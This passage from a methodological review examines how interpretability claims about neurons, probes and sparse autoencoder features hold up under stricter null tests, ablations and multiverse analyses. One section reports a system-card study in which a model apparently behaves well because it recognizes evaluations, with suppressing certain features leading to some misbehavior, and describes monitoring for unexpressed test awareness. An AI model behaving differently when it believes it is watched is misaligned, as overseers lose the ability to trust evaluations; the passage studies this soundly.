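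Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee limits the share of false findings to 10 percent on average, but any one list can have more. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10 percent of the 129 findings are false, which is too strong. The knockoffs also contain random noise, and Enkhbayar used only one random seed, so another seed could produce a somewhat different list.

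### Are the other features noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of highly active features encode information about sentiment and that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations. The method does not support the claim about the 75 percent, because its failure to select a feature is not evidence that the feature is unrelated to sentiment.

The threshold appears to have excluded some real features. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive W, so at most 180 had a negative one. Features that add no information should be split about evenly between positive and negative scores, so they can account for only about 180 of the positive ones. That leaves about 150 features that add information, give or take 20. If 10 percent of the 129 selected features are false, the selection includes only about 116 of those 150.

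The test could miss many more features because of redundancy. A knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information when the classifier already has all the others. If two features are both active on words of praise, neither adds much to the other, so the test may select neither even though each tracks sentiment well. Near-duplicates also weaken the test for every other feature. Enkhbayar used one value of s for all 512 features, and the method has to keep s small if any combination of features is nearly redundant. A small s makes each knockoff almost a copy of its original, so the classifier has little basis for preferring either.

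The 10 percent guarantee may not hold. Knockoffs require no assumption about how sentiment depends on the features, but they do require the features' joint distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated with a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve). Sparse features are zero most of the time and never negative. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2 percent of inputs, and a Gaussian variable with the same average and variance would be negative more than 40 percent of the time. A classifier might rely more on an original than on its knockoff, or the reverse, just because their distributions have different shapes. The true false discovery rate could then be above or below 10 percent.

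As evidence that the selected features are real, Enkhbayar reports that their average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rejected features, and that the two groups differed with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.79. But this is double dipping, because the same scores determined which features were in each group. Selecting the top quarter of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 2 and a larger effect size, about 2.7.

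The classifier's accuracy of 77.4 percent is also weak evidence, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. A least-squares classifier with 1,024 inputs and no penalty, trained on 4,096 coin tosses, would get about 72 percent of those same tosses right.

Chance produces negative scores for features that add nothing, and the method uses these scores to estimate the number of false findings. Enkhbayar nevertheless interprets the most negative scores as a sign that some features are actively misleading.

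Knockoffs are still useful, because a list of 129 features with an approximate error rate is much better than a list of 1,788 that is mostly false. But the 25 percent figure describes only what one test could detect among the most active 1.6 percent of the dictionary.

### From association to intervention

Researchers often select features in order to change the model's behavior, but a feature's association with a concept can be a poor guide to the effect of changing that feature. Suppose two features always have the same activity in ordinary text, but the model uses only the second. Their correlations with the output are identical, however much text the researcher collects, yet changing the first feature alone has no effect on the output.

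Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result and point out that controlling the false discovery rate, for example with knockoffs, does not solve the problem. They used a test of importance and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, then intervened on those features with new prompts.

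For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one Gemma model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

Their broader comparison used the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature's activity changed slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. For the selected features, the effect estimated from the gradient was typically 3 to 5 percent of what a probe's weights implied. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe.

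The probe's figures are below 50 percent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier. This is still a failure in practice, because ablation also removes a feature at earlier positions.

Choosing features by their gradients gave larger ablation effects on new prompts than choosing them by correlation, for every model and task. It also beat the importance test in three of the four models. But a gradient describes only small changes, and its predictions became unreliable when Guo and colleagues pushed features far beyond their normal activity.

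### Enriched features and their effects

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a feature that passes a test of association also passes a test of use, in two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 6,144 or 8,192 features on each layer and divided 1,200 Wikipedia passages into three parts.

1. Train the autoencoder on 60 percent of the passages.
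2. On another 20 percent, find the next token that is most enriched when a feature is active. If "London" comes next at 0.1 percent of all positions but at 2 percent of those where the feature is active, its enrichment is 20. This token becomes the feature's concept, and the feature passes if the enrichment is above 4.
3. On the final 20 percent, ablate the feature. Measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the concept, minus how much worse it becomes elsewhere.
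4. Divide this difference by its standard error. Ablation supports the feature if the result is above 1.96 and the model did become worse at predicting the concept.

The concept has to occur at least 60 times in step 2. Without that rule, the highest scores went to features whose tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times, because a feature that is active on every occurrence of a rare token has very high enrichment.

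The researchers first checked the enrichment test with four kinds of null feature in each layer:

- a random direction
- the direction of the most enriched feature with its entries shuffled
- the same direction with noise added
- the feature that was active least often

All 16 nulls failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. This offers limited reassurance because the noisy copies, which were meant to be the hardest nulls, had lost nearly all the enrichment of their originals, which scored 137 to 187. In an earlier version of the experiment, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed. Even if the nulls were independent, 16 failures would be compatible with a pass rate of up to 17 percent. Between a third and a half of the eligible real features passed.

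The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer. They compared each feature with three controls from the same layer that had similar activity but different concepts, and counted the majority result of the three comparisons. The last two columns of the table show a check on the ablation test, using directions that should strongly affect the prediction of the concept.

| Model and layer | Features tested | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Check: effect detected | Check: effect in the wrong direction |
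|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | | |

Enrichment is informative, since ablation supported 183 of the 405 enriched features but only two of the controls. However, more than half of the enriched features failed the ablation test, even though they had passed a test that rejected every null.

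The figure of 0.005 slightly exaggerates the contrast. A feature with no effect has about a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding 1.96, and requiring two of three controls to exceed it makes a false positive much rarer. With a single control for each feature, the rate was 0.02, about what chance would produce. The researchers adopted the two-of-three rule and several other changes after seeing the results of a first run. The main finding does not depend on these changes, since the first run gave 0.46 for enriched features and 0.07 for controls.

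The figure of 0.45 is less certain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.58. The interval is about as wide as it would be for 45 independent features, because many features share a concept and the layers differ. Another 191 of the 600 selected features had concepts that were too rare in the final passages to test. The concept for 118 of them was "send", part of the name "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the final passages. Counting all the untested features as failures would lower the share to 0.31.

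Some features may also have failed because the ablation test missed real effects. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 percent of the directions used to check it, so low sensitivity to strong effects cannot explain why it supported only 40 percent of the enriched features there. But those directions came from the gradient of the concept's own prediction, and real features may have weaker effects, which the test would detect less often. The check failed in Pythia-410M, so the test's sensitivity in that model is unknown. In layer 8, for example, removing the directions usually harmed the prediction of the concept less than other predictions.

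More features passed when the researchers instead activated them where they were normally inactive. This made the concept easier to predict for 65 percent of features, and 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of the increase may come from effects that any active feature would have.

How the concept is defined also matters. A feature for English surnames might have "send" as its most enriched token, but ablating it would affect many names and might not harm "send" in particular. It would fail as a feature for "send" even though it has a clear role in the model.

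### A named feature in a safety evaluation

AI companies have begun to use sparse features to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports one such investigation. Anthropic trained an autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version from late-stage training with the final version. It ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave.

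A feature labeled "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first in two of the four sets of scenarios, third in another and fifth in the last. Researchers wrote the label by hand after looking at text that activated the feature and words it made more likely, such as "fraud". They chose this feature and three others from top-ten lists that also included "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" and "Word fragments and partial tokens". They then added six features found by ad hoc methods and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

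Without intervention, the model misbehaved on none of 100 test prompts and stated on more than 80 percent of them that it might be in a test. Anthropic then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn. Suppressing any one of them made such statements less common, and suppressing some led to misbehavior, at a rate of up to 8 or 9 percent. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen sparse features as strongly as the named features. This reduced the statements less and never led to misbehavior.

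This control is useful evidence that disturbing the model is not enough to cause misbehavior. But with ten random features, the lowest possible rank-based p-value for any direction is 1/11, or about 0.09. Correcting for 14 directions would take at least 279 random features. Testing more prompts would not lower this limit, because the comparison is between directions.

The random features may also be barely active on these scenarios, whereas Anthropic chose "Fake or suspicious content" because it had become more active on them. Features such as the one for JSON colons would be better controls, since their activity also rose on these scenarios but their labels have nothing to do with tests. Anthropic also adjusted the strength of the intervention by hand to make its effects as visible as possible without making the output incoherent, which could exaggerate the effects.

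Even a real effect would not show that the feature represents awareness of being tested. The scenarios involve fraud and destroyed evidence, so suppressing a feature that responds to suspicious content could make the model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not it recognizes a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine awareness of tests with good behavior, but considers this unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to ethics.

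Anthropic also checked whether the four features from the top-ten lists predicted behavior without intervention, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good from bad behavior only slightly better than chance. They may therefore influence behavior, but they explain little of why the model misbehaves in some responses and not others.

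The result did not hold in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Hua, who ran similar steering experiments, notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that suppressing such directions again made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehavior. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling the tests. Hua suspects that changes in training made Opus 4.5 less dependent on recognizing a test as a cue to behave well.

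Later evaluations combine sparse features with other tools or replace them. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview used both sparse features and directions for emotions, but did not report both for the episodes most relevant to safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead uses a network that translates activations into written descriptions. A Claude model searched these descriptions for thoughts that the tested model had not expressed, including awareness of being tested. It mostly examined conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Running the same search on ordinary conversations would give a baseline for how often it reports awareness of a test when there is no test.

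## How often reported selectivity survives across the cases

In most of the nine cases, a stricter test removed some but not all of the reported selectivity. The table gives one main claim from each case.

| Claim | Score | Usual baseline | Stricter null or test | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons together carry information that neither carries alone | plug-in synergy | zero | estimated sampling bias | Part: about 11 to 63 percent |
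| A cell in the hippocampus encodes position | spatial information | randomly scattered spikes | circularly shifted spikes | Part: fewer cells pass |
| A dead salmon's brain responds to social photographs | voxels with p < 0.001 | each voxel on its own | correction for 8,064 tests | None |
| ELMo represents parts of speech | probe accuracy | guessing | a random tag for each word | Part: a lead of 26 points for a linear probe, 4.5 with a hidden layer |
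| Training taught BERT about sentiment | probe accuracy | guessing | 100 random networks | None detected |
| A neuron in TabPFN stands for a diagnosis | information and selectivity | formula assuming independent ranks | shuffled patient visits | Part: under 1 percent of neurons; untrained network not tested |
| A written label describes a GPT-2 XL neuron | correlation on top-and-random excerpts | zero | phrases that fit the label or activate the neuron | Part: F1 of 0.56 |
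| Sparse features reflect what Pythia learned | label score | 0.5 | autoencoders trained on random models | None detected in the largest model |
| A sparse feature in Pythia carries its most enriched token | enrichment | random directions | ablation, compared with matched features | Part: 45 percent of features |

Researchers mostly apply strict tests to claims they already doubt, and the salmon was certain to fail, so these cases don't show that a third of reported selectivity is spurious. Some scores outside the table hardly changed. The bias correction for the fly's motion-sensitive neuron, for example, was about one part in a thousand.

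### Surveys of reporting practice

No representative survey has counted how many interpretability papers report a null distribution, select units on separate data or correct for the number of tests. The closest comparison is in brain imaging, where surveys of fMRI papers from 2008 found correction for multiple tests in 71 percent and double dipping in at least 42 percent.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Seven had no test that could have refuted the claim, and the other three had only a partial check. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and do not offer the result as an estimate for the field. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, the result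 would be compatible with up to 26 percent of all papers having such a section. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, who found no such section either, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

In a larger survey, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They judged that 53.5 percent could give readers a stronger impression than the method supports. This figure depends heavily on their reading of "encodes" as a claim about what the network would have done with the same input if its activity had been different. A paper that trains a probe and concludes that a layer "encodes" tense therefore counts as overstated, even if its authors mean only that a probe can read tense from the layer. Accepting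 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrases lowered the figure to 47 percent. Language models classified the claims, and the survey did not count nulls or corrections.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews how researchers evaluated explanations of AI systems more generally. It lists 62 papers that checked whether explanations agreed with existing knowledge of the subject, but only three that retrained the model on randomly changed labels to see whether the explanations changed too. Agreement with existing knowledge is weak evidence, because a biased search also tends to return explanations that look right.

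Interpretability has no survey of its studies' statistical practices like the one that exists for SMOTE, a method of generating artificial examples of rare classes. Of the 71 studies in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), 27 corrected for multiple comparisons, 19 ran several tests without correction and 19 reported no test. Only 24 gave standard deviations. For interpretability, a random sample of 100 papers would be enough to estimate each percentage to within about 10 points.

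### Which bias matters most

Which source of inflation is largest depends on the amount of data and the size of the search. Suppose half of all inputs contain a concept, and a researcher sorts each neuron's activity into 16 bins. The best neuron in an untrained network, in this example, has a true score of 0.1 bits because it responds to particular words.

With 200 independent inputs, a neuron unrelated to the concept scores 0.05 bits on average, and the best of 10,000 such neurons scores about 0.16. At that sample size, selecting the best neuron is a bigger problem than omitting the untrained-network baseline. With 100,000 inputs, the two chance scores fall to about 0.0001 and 0.0003 bits, but the untrained network still scores 0.1.

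Sampling bias dominates when researchers test a few units on few trials, as in many brain recordings. Rare concepts create the same problem even in large datasets. Selection bias dominates when researchers search thousands of voxels, neurons or sparse features with limited data.

Researchers usually have plenty of text for testing language models, so the choice of baseline often matters most. But small samples are still a problem when each measurement takes a lot of compute, as with neuron labels written by GPT-4 and some intervention experiments.

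### Matching the null to the claim

Each of the four meanings of "encodes" needs its own comparison:

- **The unit's activity depends on the concept.** Shuffle the labels, or shift the activity in time if the signals drift. After a search, compare the best unit with the highest score from each shuffle.
- **A simple rule can read the concept.** Test the rule on new inputs. Compare it with always guessing the most common answer, with a rule that sees only the current word, and with a probe trained on random labels for each word.
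- **Training put the concept there.** Run the same analysis on untrained networks of the same design.
- **The network uses the unit.** Ablate the unit or replace its activity, and do the same to equally active units that are unrelated to the concept.

A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. A neuron that barely distinguishes German from English passes a shuffle test if there is enough text. The sentiment probes on BERT did better than chance but no better than probes on untrained networks. More than half of the enriched features in Pythia failed the ablation test.

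Passing the test for use doesn't guarantee passing the others either, as the middle layers of the object-counting image models showed. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

Joshi and colleagues point out that an ablation's average effect over many prompts doesn't show that the ablated component was necessary for the output on any particular prompt. Reading a concept accurately also doesn't guarantee that researchers can use it to improve the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that interventions could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

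### How much the analyst's choices matter

Researchers who test the same claim on the same data can still reach different conclusions. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its normal methods. No two teams analyzed the data the same way.

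For one hypothesis, 84 percent of teams reported a significant result. For three others 6 percent did, and for the remaining five between 21 and 37 percent did. On average, 20 percent of teams disagreed with the majority, so two randomly chosen teams gave different answers about 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if each team had tossed a coin.

The teams' brain maps agreed more than their yes-or-no conclusions did. Before thresholding, most teams' maps correlated strongly, and combining the maps revealed consistent activity for most hypotheses. Part of the disagreement therefore came from reducing similar evidence to a yes or no. Some teams also made errors, including four whose models failed to separate the effect of possible gains from general activity during the task. Methods for combining analyses, such as the one in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in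 neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, assume that every analysis is correct.

Researchers also overestimated how often teams would find a significant result. In prediction markets on the share of teams that would, team members forecast an average of 60 percent and other researchers 69 percent, while the actual average was about 28 percent.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is a similar study of circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a network's behavior. Mahale used a standard test in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed program to describe each circuit by its size and by whether it was mainly in early, middle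 or late layers.

In 73.2 percent of pairs, the two circuits had different descriptions. The most common description, a large circuit in early layers, fit 41 percent of circuits, and the next most common, a small circuit in late layers, fit 28 percent. The most influential setting was the measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Even with that measure held fixed, 59.4 percent of pairs had different descriptions.

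Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the descriptions and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1 percent of pairs disagreed about the layers. This average includes circuits with at least 5,000 connections, which all gave the same answer. Among smaller circuits, about 45 percent of pairs disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often overall, in 38 percent of pairs, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model.

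The 73.2 percent can't be compared directly with the 30 percent for the fMRI teams, because nine possible descriptions allow more disagreement than a yes or no. Mahale also gave every combination of settings equal weight, whereas the fMRI teams made choices they would make in their own research. The circuit results come from one small model and one task, so they don't show how often published circuits would change.

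In the study closest to claims about single units, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the written labels of the same sparse features in two language models. They varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Average scores were fairly stable. For Pythia-160M, the average score for telling activating passages from others was between 0.655 and 0.688 in all four text collections.

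The scores of individual features were much less stable. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as chance would predict. To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

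Across random draws, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of scores for telling passages apart was 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in the larger model. A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy or that the features are about equally easy to label. Either way, a high score on one draw is a poor reason to single out a feature. The design of the autoencoder explained at most 11 percent of the variation in any score, so we can't reliably compare designs across papers that use different scoring procedures.

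### A working procedure

These problems suggest an order of work for testing whether a unit encodes a concept.

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the concept, the kind of unit, the range of inputs, the score and which meaning of "encodes" applies.
2. **Split the data.** Use one part to choose units, layers and cut-offs, and another to measure the effect. Keep each document or recording session whole, so that near-copies of the same observation don't end up in both parts.
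3. **Choose the null.** Pick the one that matches the claim before looking at the test data, and repeat every step of the analysis on it.
4. **Correct for the search.** Count everything tried, including layers, time delays and alternative scores.
5. **Report the excess over the null, with its uncertainty.** Repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and report how much the result changes.
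6. **Intervene.** If the claim is that the network uses the unit, change its activity on new inputs and compare the effect with that of matched controls.

In step 4, researchers have to decide which tests to group together. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks trained on gene activity, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 95 p-values from its main tests, and 63 remained significant. It then repeated the correction with two other groupings of the tests. Of its 17 main conclusions, 12 held up under all three groupings.

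Step 5 can change how impressive a result looks. Suppose a probe on a trained network has an accuracy of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.015, and probes on 20 untrained networks average 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The trained network's advantage is 0.06, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.03 to 0.09. Comparing 0.90 only with a chance level of 0.5 would suggest an advantage of 0.40. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

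Step 6 needs measures of uncertainty too. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarize interventions with a single number, even when they monitor results during the experiment. Stopping as soon as the results look good makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee's intervals remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. When Asiaee applied them to circuits in GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

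### Costs, and the case for lighter standards

Stricter testing misses more real effects. A test that detects an effect 80 percent of the time with all the data detects it only about 50 percent of the time with half the data. If a real feature must pass three independent tests and has an 80 percent chance of passing each, it passes all three only 51 percent of the time.

Comparing against a null can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, as with circular shifts when an animal runs regular laps, or random networks that keep their trained embeddings. Nulls vary widely in how much computation they need. Shuffling labels needs no further runs of the language model, but repeating an autoencoder study on a random model means training another autoencoder.

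*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from its recommendations. There is a good case for this when researchers can quickly test every candidate on new data, because starting with a longer list lets them miss fewer real features. In the earlier example of a search for sentiment features, the uncorrected test found ten times as many real features as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, though among many more false ones.

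The argument is weaker if nobody does the follow-up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's common faults, and both are easy to overlook once a paper presents an exploratory result as a finding. Exploratory papers can avoid much of this by stating how many candidates were searched and not presenting the scores used for selection as effect sizes.

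Claims that companies or regulators will act on need stricter standards. Mahale proposes that developers include an explanation in regulatory documents only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, with 80 percent as the most lenient threshold. None of the circuit descriptions met that threshold. Even with only two possible descriptions, the more common one accounted for 73 percent of the analyses.
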